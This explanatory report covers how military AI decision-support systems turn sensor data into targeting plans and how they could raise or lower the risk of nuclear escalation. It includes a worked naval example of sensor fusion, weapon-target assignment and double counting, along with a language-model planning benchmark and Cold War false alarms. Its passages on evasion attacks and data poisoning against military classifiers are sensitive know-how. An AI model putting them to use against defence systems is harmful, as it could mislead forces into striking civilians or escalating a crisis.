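# Military AI that turns sensor data into battle plans, and the risk of escalation between nuclear-armed states

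## What these systems are, and how they could affect a nuclear crisis

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. The data come from satellites, radars, sonars, intercepted communications and public sources such as social media. The output may be a map of enemy vehicles, a forecast of their movements, or a ranked list of targets with a weapon for each. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early versions relied on elaborate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers increasingly train the software to find patterns in large volumes of data. This method, machine learning, accounts for most of what people in the field now call artificial intelligence (AI).

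Armed forces want such software largely because their sensors collect more data than their analysts can read. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University finds that interest is especially strong at the operational level of war, between individual battles and overall strategy, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly and lives depend on the result. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), divide the software's work into three functions. Descriptive software organises data so that a unit can see its situation. Predictive software looks for patterns that point to future events. Prescriptive software proposes courses of action, which are plans that state which forces do what, where, when and with which weapons.

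One product may do all of this in a single session. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an example in which an analyst asks for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and online posts by nearby civilians. (Combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is where is called sensor fusion.) It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. The analyst picks a target and receives options that pair available aircraft or launchers with munitions. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area, and the revised plan involves a larger blast. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the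 added danger to bystanders against the chance that the target escapes.

### Where the human stands

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare these weapons with decision support systems by their place in the targeting cycle, a planner's version of what soldiers call the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result). Their cycle has four phases: commanders set objectives, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the effect. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out the mission, whereas decision support systems can be used at several points, including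 the early ones, where staff decide what counts as a target.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier may fire on it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software has no effect until a person acts on it. The need for human action is sometimes a strong safeguard. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction between the two systems becomes less clear in practice, because an operator who relies too heavily on the software can end up passively approving its recommendations. This tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is usually called automation bias.

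### Single-purpose systems and general-purpose models

Most military software of this sort does one kind of task, such as detecting launches, tracking objects or assigning weapons. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, call it "narrow" AI and describe it as brittle, meaning that it works reliably only for the tasks and surroundings its developers had in mind. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks it was not specifically built for. It is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and can summarise a report, answer a question or draft a plan.

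Single-purpose image classifiers and language models have different weaknesses. An image classifier tends to fail when the scene no longer resembles its training data. A language model can also state something false with confidence and, as CSET notes, make up a justification for it. An operator who can question the software in plain English and get fluent answers may easily overestimate what it can do.

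Early debate about AI and nuclear war was almost entirely about single-purpose software. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, described the AI of the day as impressive but "specialized". Products now combine single-purpose and general-purpose systems. Wood and colleagues describe the parts of MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir. Computer-vision models identify vehicles and buildings in images, language-processing software searches text for hostile actors and their intentions, simple rules trigger alerts that users define, and a plain-language interface takes questions. Much of this description rests on Palantir's own claims. Another Palantir product, the Maven Smart System, reportedly includes a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude. Other tools remain narrow, such as the face-recognition service that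 Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another, so a claim that "AI" caused or prevented something means little unless one knows which component did what.

### The vocabulary of a nuclear crisis

Nuclear strategy has its own terms, and five of them are indispensable here.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with a missile submarine hidden at sea has it, because the submarine can fire even if the attack destroys every airfield and silo at home.

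Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. For example, two states whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive a first strike can get through a border clash without using nuclear weapons, because neither loses its ability to retaliate by waiting.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the warning sensors, communication links and procedures that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. It includes satellites that detect missile launches and the links that carry a president's orders to submarines.

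Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, fires short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, so an enemy that destroys one to stop a conventional barrage may also destroy a nuclear weapon.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state does something it doesn't expect the other side to see as escalatory, but the other side does. For example, a cyberattack meant to disable an army's reconnaissance might hit a satellite that also serves nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish this from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and from accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised acts.

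Decision-support software is relevant to nuclear risk even when it has no connection to a nuclear launcher, because armed forces are using it in conventional war. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, assumes that the most likely paths to nuclear use involve a major conventional war.

### Three routes from a narrow system to escalation

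In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, sorted the participants' opinions into camps. "Complacents" thought the relevant tasks were too hard for AI to matter much. "Alarmists" thought that even an algorithm that barely worked would frighten an adversary, and could fail if anyone relied on it. "Subversionists" pointed out that an enemy will try to deceive the software, which could either stabilise or destabilise the balance. SIPRI followed with a two-year project and workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, which produced the 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues. This work and later research point to three ways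 a system built for a single task might push a crisis towards nuclear use, none of which requires a computer to control the launch of nuclear weapons.

Software could wrongly report an attack or preparations for one. This error is most dangerous when a state keeps missiles ready to fire within minutes based on a warning, as SIPRI says Russia and the United States do, because its leaders may have to decide whether to launch before any warhead has landed to confirm the alarm.

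There are several reasons to expect such errors. Nobody has recorded data from a nuclear exchange, so developers must train and test on simulations, exercises or other crises. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, regards the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to safe use. Geist and Lohn fairly point out that human advisers have no experience of nuclear war to learn from either. An adversary can also tamper with training data or, without access to the software, manipulate what the system's sensors detect. Intentions are also harder to predict, in principle, than where a ballistic missile will land, because no comparable physical law determines whether a government that has moved its missiles out of barracks means to use them. A system must infer intentions from behaviour, and a worried government can behave much like an aggressive one.

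A false report does harm only if people believe it, and automation bias makes that more likely. Even operators who fully understand the software's logic may lack the time to check its output. Geist and Lohn add that a state might come to think a first strike feasible if it were convinced that it could trick the enemy's software into classing a real attack as harmless.

**Less time for judgement.** Even if the software is accurate, its speed can be a problem. If one side can find targets and assign weapons in minutes, the other must move, hide or fire within those minutes, which gives it a strong reason to buy similar software. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision times among the human-factors problems, along with misplaced trust and the loss of skills that operators no longer practise.

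Leaders keep their formal authority in this process, but they lose the chance to ask where a recommendation came from or what the software left out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software frames the choice before any human considers it, since someone who receives three ranked options is unlikely to look for a fourth, such as waiting until morning.

How much this matters depends on the state. Chernavskikh and Palayer observe that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so launching them would take longer. France has no launch-on-warning policy. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require the consent of a collective body. Distance also matters, because missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrive sooner.

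Software can also raise the risk of escalation by making a state fear for its retaliatory forces, even if no one makes a mistake or acts in haste. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by being hard to find. If a rival's software gets better at combining satellite images, sonar readings and patterns of past movement to find them, their owner cannot be sure how good that software is. In a crisis, that state may decide to use its weapons before it loses them. Short of that, it may raise alert levels, automate parts of its launch procedure or build more missiles, all of which can alarm the rival in turn.

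Geist and Lohn argue that the tracking software "needs only to be perceived as capable" to have this effect, and suggest that a capability that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. Boulanin and colleagues add that a government may react to a rival's investment in AI long before any system enters service. The suspicion is hard to dispel because inspectors cannot check an algorithm the way they count launchers and warheads. Conventional weapons make the problem worse because a threat to destroy nuclear forces with ordinary precision missiles is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

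Some states have more reason than others to fear losing their second-strike forces. SIPRI researchers expect key parts of these forces in technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, because an attacker that locates them must still destroy many hardened or dispersed targets. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. A government could still greatly overestimate the danger to its own forces.

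### How AI could steady a crisis

Early writing on the subject focused on these dangers. McDonnell and colleagues found that by 2023 the literature had moved towards the view that AI could either raise or lower nuclear risk. The argument that it could lower the risk deserves serious consideration.

Software can recognise a pattern in sensor data faster than a person can, and Messmer argues that in early warning this could give leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate. Governments have an incentive to launch before incoming missiles arrive, so that an attacker knows retaliation will come, but being ready to do so means a malfunction could be catastrophic. More reliable warning would ease that trade-off. Better intelligence could also correct false impressions. If neither side can prepare an attack in secret, each has less reason to assume the worst about the other's exercises, and Geist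 and Lohn imagine that this reassurance might eventually permit smaller arsenals.

Boulanin and colleagues add that AI could protect command networks against cyberattack and equipment failure, help delivery systems survive, give leaders more realistic war games, and make violations of arms-control treaties easier to detect. A weaker state might use it to make its retaliatory force more secure, which would restore a balance. The software's vulnerability to deception can also be stabilizing, because a state that knows how to fool its rival's tracking system has less reason to fear it.

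Geist and Lohn say the more optimistic outcomes depend on demanding conditions. Both sides would need comparable intelligence, since a state that knows it is more exposed than its rival will grow more suspicious. Both would also need peaceful intentions, because good information about a hostile neighbour is not reassuring. The software would have to be as reliable as its users believed. Even then, a government sure that it could predict the other side's breaking point might push closer to it. The workshop participants thought the riskiest period would come just after a new capability arrived, before users had learned its limits. One proposal from the same study is for a state to share its escalation-advice software with the adversary, so that neither could misjudge the other's threshold. The drawback is that the adversary could then act right up to that threshold, or study the software for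 ways to deceive it.

Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone being the decisive trigger for nuclear use, and they judged political tension, poor communication and unclear signals to be at least as important. That is a reasonable limit on how much weight to give technology, though all three routes operate through those same conditions.

Both the hopes and the fears about decision time start from the fact that faster processing saves some minutes. If warning software confirms or dismisses an alarm sooner and the armed forces leave the rest of the timetable alone, a leader has longer to think. If commanders use the saved minutes to strike sooner, and the other side does the same, both leaders have less time than before. Which of these happens depends on procedures, alert levels and the two governments' expectations, not on the software.

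## How sensor data becomes a recommended plan: a worked example

A navy is watching a strait during a limited conventional war when an unidentified ship appears, heading east from a lighthouse. The navy's long-range radar detects the ship, a satellite picks up its radio emissions, a sonar array on the seabed records the sound of its propeller, and a listening station intercepts one of its radio calls. Within the hour, software recommends a strike on the ship and on an enemy radar station along the coast. The ship and the numbers in this example are fictional, but the methods are standard.

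The navy needs several sensors. A single sensor can hardly supply an object's identity, accurate position and description at once, according to *NavEYE* (2026), which presents a sensor system for automated vessels. Almost all the software that combines this information is single-purpose, and much of its mathematics is older than machine learning. A general-purpose language model is used only near the end of the process.

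### Detection thresholds

A radar sends out pulses and measures how much energy comes back from each patch of sea. Waves and electronic noise produce readings too, so the software reports a detection only where the reading exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which means about two-thirds of readings fall within 1 unit of the average. The ship's echo averages 6, with the same standard deviation, and the radar scans 100,000 patches in each sweep. With the threshold at 5, noise causes a false alarm about once in 35 sweeps, but the radar misses the ship in roughly one sweep out of six. Lowering the threshold to 3 reduces the misses to about one in 740 sweeps but raises the false alarms to about 135 per sweep.

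Changing the threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and missed targets; that takes a better sensor or more looks at the same patch. The number of contacts on an analyst's screen therefore depends partly on a setting that someone chose, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the threat. *Radar networks* (2020), a review, describes, for example, a method that gives each radar its own transmission power and false-alarm rate to keep the whole network within its energy limits.

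Later stages can remove many of the false alarms, because a real ship's detections form a plausible path from sweep to sweep and noise usually doesn't. *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports good results for tracking a single target among many false alarms, and its tests included a radar that detected the target only 40% of the time. Tracking several ships close together is harder, and the paper leaves that to future work.

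### Time alignment and matching

The sensors don't all observe the ship at the same time. The radar last detected it at 14:00, 5 km east of the lighthouse and moving east at 15 km/h. At 14:20 the satellite passes over and locates a radio transmitter 12 km east of the lighthouse. The two reported positions are 7 km apart, so they look like two different ships if the time difference is ignored.

The software therefore moves the radar estimate forward by 20 minutes, to 10 km, which requires a model of how such an object moves. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives the example of something that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If it is an aeroplane heading west, it is probably near Wuhan by now, but if we don't know what it is, we can only guess. The ship may have turned or slowed down since 14:00, so the forecast is less certain than the original detection, and the standard deviation has grown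 to 2 km.

Twenty minutes is a short gap for satellite surveillance. In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) describe commercial satellites that locate ships by their radio emissions, to within about 1 km in the best conditions, but pass over only about every three hours. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) describes a 2018 trial off Malta that combined satellite radar images with ships' own position broadcasts that came at least five hours apart. A ship moving at 15 km/h covers 75 km in five hours.

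The software next has to determine whether the satellite has found the same ship. It keeps a track for each object, a running estimate of its position, movement and identity, and must match every new report to a track or start a new one. It usually begins by drawing a "gate" around the expected position. The satellite report is 2 km from the forecast. The combined uncertainty of the forecast and the report is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 km, so the gap is less than one standard deviation and the match is plausible. A report 18 km away would be about eight standard deviations from the forecast, and most gates would exclude it.

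If several reports fall inside the gate, the simplest rule takes the nearest. *Real Time Lidar and Radar High-Level Fusion for Obstacle Detection and Tracking* (2018) describes another rule, which averages all of them. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps rival explanations open until later reports support one. An exact solution soon takes too much computation, because the number of possible pairings multiplies with each new report. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) points out that following an object that turns conflicts with rejecting false detections. A gate wide enough to keep track of the ship when it changes course also lets in noise.

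Grimm and colleagues measured how accurate the matching is. They took the tracks of cargo ships off the United States from January 2024, simulated satellite detections of them, and used software to match each detection to a ship. When there was more than one candidate, the best version of their statistical model picked the right ship 86% of the time. A simple rule based on distance and time did better, at 90%. The simulation created each detection by adding random error to a position the ship had reported, and left out the ship's movement between the report and the detection, so real detections would probably be harder to match.

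The tracks in that test came from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their name, position and course. The software has found no AIS broadcast that matches the ship in the strait, so the ship may not be broadcasting. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) cautions against calling an unmatched satellite detection a "dark vessel", meaning a ship that is hiding on purpose, unless the developers have documented how they do the matching. A small timing error can make a ship that is broadcasting look as if it isn't.

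### Combining two positions

At 14:20 the software has two estimates of the ship's distance from the lighthouse: 10 km from the radar track, with a standard deviation of 2 km, and 12 km from the satellite, with a standard deviation of 1 km. A plain average of 11 km would treat them as equally good. Inverse-variance weighting gives more influence to the more precise estimate. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 4 for the radar and 1 for the satellite, and the weights are 1/4 and 1:

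(10 × 0.25 + 12 × 1) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 11.6 km

The combined estimate has a variance of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.9 km. It is slightly more precise than the satellite's estimate and far more precise than the radar's.

This calculation is the core of the Kalman filter, the most common method of tracking moving objects. The filter predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. Here it moves 80% of the way, from 10 to 11.6 (10 + 0.8 × 2), because the radar track contributes 4 of the 5 units of variance. The filter starts its next prediction from this result and repeats the cycle with each report.

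If the errors in the two estimates are independent, this is the best possible combination by several criteria, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. Errors are independent when knowing the radar's error would not help you predict the satellite's. In military networks, errors are often not independent.

### Identity and double counting

The software also needs to estimate what the ship is. On this route, one ship in ten is an enemy missile boat and the rest are merchant ships, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The intercepted radio call is of a type that is six times as likely to come from a missile boat as from a merchant ship, which makes its likelihood ratio 6. The sonar recording has a likelihood ratio of 5. To combine the evidence, one multiplies:

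(1 ÷ 9) × 6 × 5 = 30 ÷ 9

Odds of 30 to 9 correspond to a probability of 30/39, or 77%. This probability depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often an event occurs before considering any new evidence. That dependence is a particular problem for systems that warn of nuclear attack.

Now suppose that the sonar recording was ambiguous, and the operator labelled the sound a missile boat because they had heard about the radio intercept. The sonar report then adds no evidence to the intercept, and only the factor of 6 should count. The odds that the ship is a missile boat are 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%, so it is more likely to be a merchant vessel. The software cannot tell from the reports alone that the sonar label depended on the intercept, because the reports come from different sensors, in different formats, and agree.

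Double counting distorts positions as well. If the satellite's estimate of 12 km reaches the software both directly and through an ally's database, the calculation includes it twice. The result moves to 11.8 km, and its stated standard deviation falls from 0.9 to 0.7 km, although there is no new information. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which two copies of one estimate, each with a variance of 1, appear to justify a variance of 0.5. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation* adds that the false precision persists, because a filter that understates the uncertainty in its estimate gives little weight to later reports that could correct it.

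Engineers call this "data incest" or rumour propagation. Wider sharing of data makes it more likely. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a modern decision-support system: it takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other users, and connects directly to existing military systems. The last two give a report more routes by which to come back looking like fresh evidence. A single busy sensor can have a similar effect. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a sensor can flood the system with reports from one area, which can lead people and computers to give that area too much weight.

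One remedy is to record where each piece of information came from. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that exact fusion across a network requires this "pedigree" for every exchange. The record is difficult to keep when a source is secret, or when one operator passed the information to another in conversation. Another remedy is covariance intersection, a cautious method for cases where nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. Applied to the two distances from the lighthouse, it would keep the satellite's 12 km and leave its standard deviation at 1 km. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that this method causes a modest loss of accuracy. It also recommends comparing a system's actual errors with its predicted ones, since a lasting mismatch suggests that the designers have overlooked a timing error or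 a shared source.

### Assigning weapons to targets

The navy has two weapons available, A and B, and wants to hit both the ship and the coastal radar station. The staff value a confirmed missile boat at 13 points and a merchant ship at zero. The ship has a 77% probability of being a missile boat, so it is worth 10 points. The radar station is worth 6. Weapon A has an 80% chance of hitting the ship and a 70% chance of hitting the station. Weapon B has a 60% chance of hitting the ship and a 20% chance of hitting the station.

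Dividing weapons among targets is called the weapon-target assignment problem. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which the software multiplies each target's value by its chance of surviving, adds up the results, and looks for the plan with the lowest total. A target survives only if every weapon sent against it misses, so two weapons with hit probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 leave it a 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 chance of surviving.

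| Weapon A goes to | Weapon B goes to | Ship: value × survival | Station: value × survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Station | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Station | Ship | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Ship | Ship | 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 | 6 × 1 = 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Station | Station | 10 × 1 = 10.0 | 6 × 0.24 = 1.4 | 11.4 |

The best plan sends the better weapon against the station and weapon B against the ship, which leaves 5.8. Sending the better weapon against the ship, the more valuable target, leaves 6.8, because weapon B is reasonably good against the ship but almost useless against the station. A person can work this out when there are only four possible plans. Twenty weapons and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶ plans, and the problem belongs to a class (NP-complete) for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, according to *Distributed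 Marginal Return* (2026).

Practical software therefore solves a simplified version of the problem, and a recommendation labelled "optimal" is the best answer to that version. Norkin replaces the curved survival function with straight-line segments, so that ordinary optimisation programs can solve the problem to any desired precision. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes systems that separate the choice of target from the steering of the interceptor. They score each pairing of interceptor and target using quantities such as distance and speed, and the designers choose how much weight each quantity gets.

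The double-counted sonar report also affects this stage, but the error isn't visible in the output. If the true probability that the ship is a missile boat is 40%, the ship is worth 5.2 points instead of 10. The best plan is still to send weapon A to the station and weapon B to the ship, but the chance that weapon B is heading for a merchant ship is 60% rather than 23%.

### The missing term for escalation

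Norkin adds to the basic formula the cost of the weapons and a minimum hit probability for targets that the commander especially wants destroyed. If the commander insists on at least a 90% chance of hitting the ship, for instance, both weapons have to go there. Neither refinement accounts for how the enemy will react.

Now suppose the coastal radar station is entangled, meaning it also feeds the enemy's nuclear warning system. The navy wants to attack it to blind the enemy's air defences, but the enemy may conclude that a nuclear first strike is coming. The station is still worth 6 points in the formula, so the recommended plan sends the best weapon at it.

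A simple way to include escalation would be to add a penalty to any plan that attacks the station. The penalty would equal the probability that the attack sets off a nuclear crisis multiplied by the harm of that crisis, measured in points. The best plan that leaves the station alone sends both weapons at the ship and scores 6.8, one point worse than the recommended plan's 5.8, so a penalty above 1 would reverse the recommendation. If the staff set the harm of a nuclear crisis at 1,000 points, the recommendation would change when the probability exceeds one in a thousand.

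To calculate such a penalty, the navy would need to know that the station has a nuclear role, which the enemy may be hiding. It would also need to estimate how this government would interpret the attack on that particular day, and there are very few comparable events to learn from. Someone would have to express the damage from a nuclear crisis on the same scale as the value of a patrol boat. The navy also couldn't simply add together the penalties for separate targets, because an enemy might tolerate the loss of one warning radar but treat the loss of three in an hour as preparation for a first strike.

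Probasco and colleagues explain that more computing power won't supply the missing probability because some uncertainty is irreducible. Thousands of coin tosses will show that a coin is fair but not how the next toss will land, and questions about what an enemy will do are partly like this. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

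Game theory partly addresses this. Norkin mentions versions of the assignment problem in which the opponent also makes choices. Such a model can account for the ship turning away or the enemy firing back. It would cover nuclear escalation only if its designers had included that among the enemy's possible moves and assigned it a numerical penalty, which would raise the same estimation problem again.

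A ban is easier to implement. The staff can forbid the software from assigning any weapon to the station, and it will find the best remaining plan. They don't need to estimate a probability, but a person still has to identify the targets with a nuclear role and list them as off-limits before the calculation begins.

### Generating and ranking courses of action

A course of action includes more than the assignment of weapons to targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how American air planners match each target with a weapon, the weapon with an aircraft, and the aircraft with a crew, escorts and tankers. Often the planners can't find an ideal match for every target, so they repeat the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare part of this work to what the routing software of parcel-delivery companies does.

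Software can generate many plans by search. It starts with a few possible opening moves, adds the possible next steps to each, and discards sequences that break a rule or score badly. It then runs the remaining plans through a simulation, often many times with different random outcomes, and ranks them by their results. Wood and colleagues write that decision-support systems contribute to the "decide" stage of military decision-making by generating, evaluating and ranking alternatives in this way.

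The ranking depends on which outcomes the simulation includes. For example, the system might compare striking the ship now with waiting for a drone to photograph it. In 90 of 100 simulated runs, the immediate strike goes well and scores 8. In the other 10, the enemy retaliates heavily and the strike scores −40, so its average is 3.2. Waiting scores 4 in every run and ranks higher. If the designers left retaliation out of the simulation, the immediate strike would score 8 in every run and rank above waiting.

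*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) describes a small research benchmark that does include an opponent. It represents plans as chains of actions with conditional branches and pits "blue" plans against "red" ones. It then scores which side has the advantage and how far the two plans are from a point where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The scores are artificial, and Vidra and Kanhai stress that the benchmark is not an operational system. They also report that the software at one stage stored the scenario description but never used it, so the plans it generated had nothing to do with the situation they were supposed to address. They found and fixed this fault.

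A language model can be added to search and simulation to read written orders and intelligence reports, turn a commander's guidance into constraints for the planning software, suggest plans that the search might not have included, and explain the results in ordinary language. In some research systems, it writes the plans itself. One example is COA-GPT, which, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), uses language models to generate and refine courses of action quickly. The US Air Force has tested how much faster such tools are than human planners.

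*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of the reasoning. It tested twenty language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, the stage where a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and wrote a brief. Another model then graded the brief against requirements that military planning experts had written, which totaled 1,257 across ten crises.

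The briefs from the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. In the main comparison of sixteen models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but 33% of those that called for a judgement not stated in any document. Six in ten failures were omissions. The models did especially badly at identifying what information the commander still needed (31%) and which decisions lay ahead (38%). An average brief also contained three to five of the errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain attribution as a confirmed fact.

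One of the fictional crises shows why the omissions matter for escalation. The United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing secondary plans for regime change. A good brief must say that the two have to stay separate, in fact and in appearance, or Havana, Moscow and Beijing will mistake the protective operation for an invasion. The benchmark treats this as a judgement the model has to infer. A brief that leaves it out may contain no false statements, so a reader who only checks the facts would miss the omission.

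Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human staffs to write briefs under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether people would do better. Four qualified planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately with one another. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells a military chatbot. Still, the gap between stated facts and inferred judgements appeared in every model, so it is unlikely to be specific to one product.

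### Technical sources of error

Probasco and colleagues propose that a commander considering such software ask how clearly its purpose is defined, whether the data support its conclusions, and what the operator and the machine can do together, given how the operator is likely to understand the output. This framework, which CSET also uses, is useful because a system can pass on one question and fail on another. In the strait, for example, the data support an estimate of the ship's position far better than any guess about its captain's intentions.

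Trained software may fail in conditions that its training data did not cover. Probasco and colleagues give the example of programs that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. They also use aerial photographs of Houston, Russia and Germany to show why a program that has learned to find flooded buildings in one place may do badly in another. The sonar classifier in the strait might have been trained on peacetime recordings from deep water. In wartime, merchant ships may switch off their broadcasts, change routes or sail close to warships, and the classifier would have no examples of that. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a system, and that units regularly renew their certification to use it.

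Poor calibration is a less visible fault. When a well-calibrated system gives ships a 77% probability of being missile boats, about 77 out of every 100 of them are. A classifier can be good at ranking ships by how suspicious they are and still state probabilities that are much too high, so *DarkVesselNet* measures calibration separately from detection and matching. The likelihood ratios of 6 and 5 in the example are also estimates. If both were really 3, the probability would be 50%.

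The wording of the output can hide this uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display giving a 90% chance of an uprising with one stating that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The longer version lets a reader ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the present one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises a related concern in its observations on a report by Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* gives an example of a future output that states 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery in the same sentence. Several separate analyses then reach the user as one proposal to approve or reject. An error in identification can spread through every later stage without the user seeing where it arose.

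The enemy in the strait has good reason to deceive the sensors. It could put a military transmitter on a merchant ship, or play a merchant ship's propeller noise from a missile boat. Some civilian ships already use similar deception. Grimm and colleagues cite a tanker that falsified its AIS position in 2023 while it loaded Iranian oil, and others that did so in 2024 to hide visits to Russian ports. The Forge, an Australian defence website, uses the term "evasion attack" for inputs that mislead a trained model without altering its training data. The ICRC warns that operators often cannot detect such manipulation, and that an enemy that keeps changing its behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete.

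Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or the databases it later consults. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* mentions techniques such as swapping the labels on training examples, and suggests that surveillance software trained on corrupted terrain data could misread a battlefield. INSS (2026), the Institute for National Security Studies in Israel, stresses that the user may never see the false material, only an output shaped by it. If the sonar and radio classifiers were both trained on the same corrupted archive, they could misidentify the same ship in the same way, and treating their agreement as independent confirmation would be another case of double counting.

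The Atlantic Council argues that these weaknesses are fundamentally similar to existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow as armed forces depend more on the software. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that combining secret intelligence with commercial and public data makes systems both more useful and more exposed. A state might poison a rival's data only to make the rival's missiles miss, but the corrupted data could also lead the rival to strike civilians or escalate.

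## Nuclear warning computers: the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and the Soviet VRYAN model

Missile-warning systems combine sensor readings much as the navy's software in the strait does, but they have far less time. In the late Cold War, a missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore could have arrived sooner. Both superpowers used computers to detect launches, count the missiles and alert commanders. These single-purpose systems followed rules written by their programmers and did not control any weapons. Several times, they reported a nuclear attack that wasn't happening.

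### The two-sensor rule

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how the system checked itself. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then tracked the missile. A fire or a glint of sunlight might trigger an infrared sensor, but it shouldn't also produce a radar track. A warning should be believed only when two sensors that measure different physical effects agree, a principle engineers call dual phenomenology.

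Checking a satellite warning against radar takes time. The satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the radars would detect submarine-launched missiles only some minutes later, and long-range missiles from Soviet territory several minutes after that. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts early in an attack, so commanders could not count on having the full system for long.

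Four command posts received warnings. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three. Two of them were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so SAC could compare NORAD's version of a submarine attack with the sensor data.

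Ambiguous signals were common, because a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch also detects other things. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about odd signals or changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". There were four between October 1979 and June 1980. The final step, a conference that included the president, had never happened.

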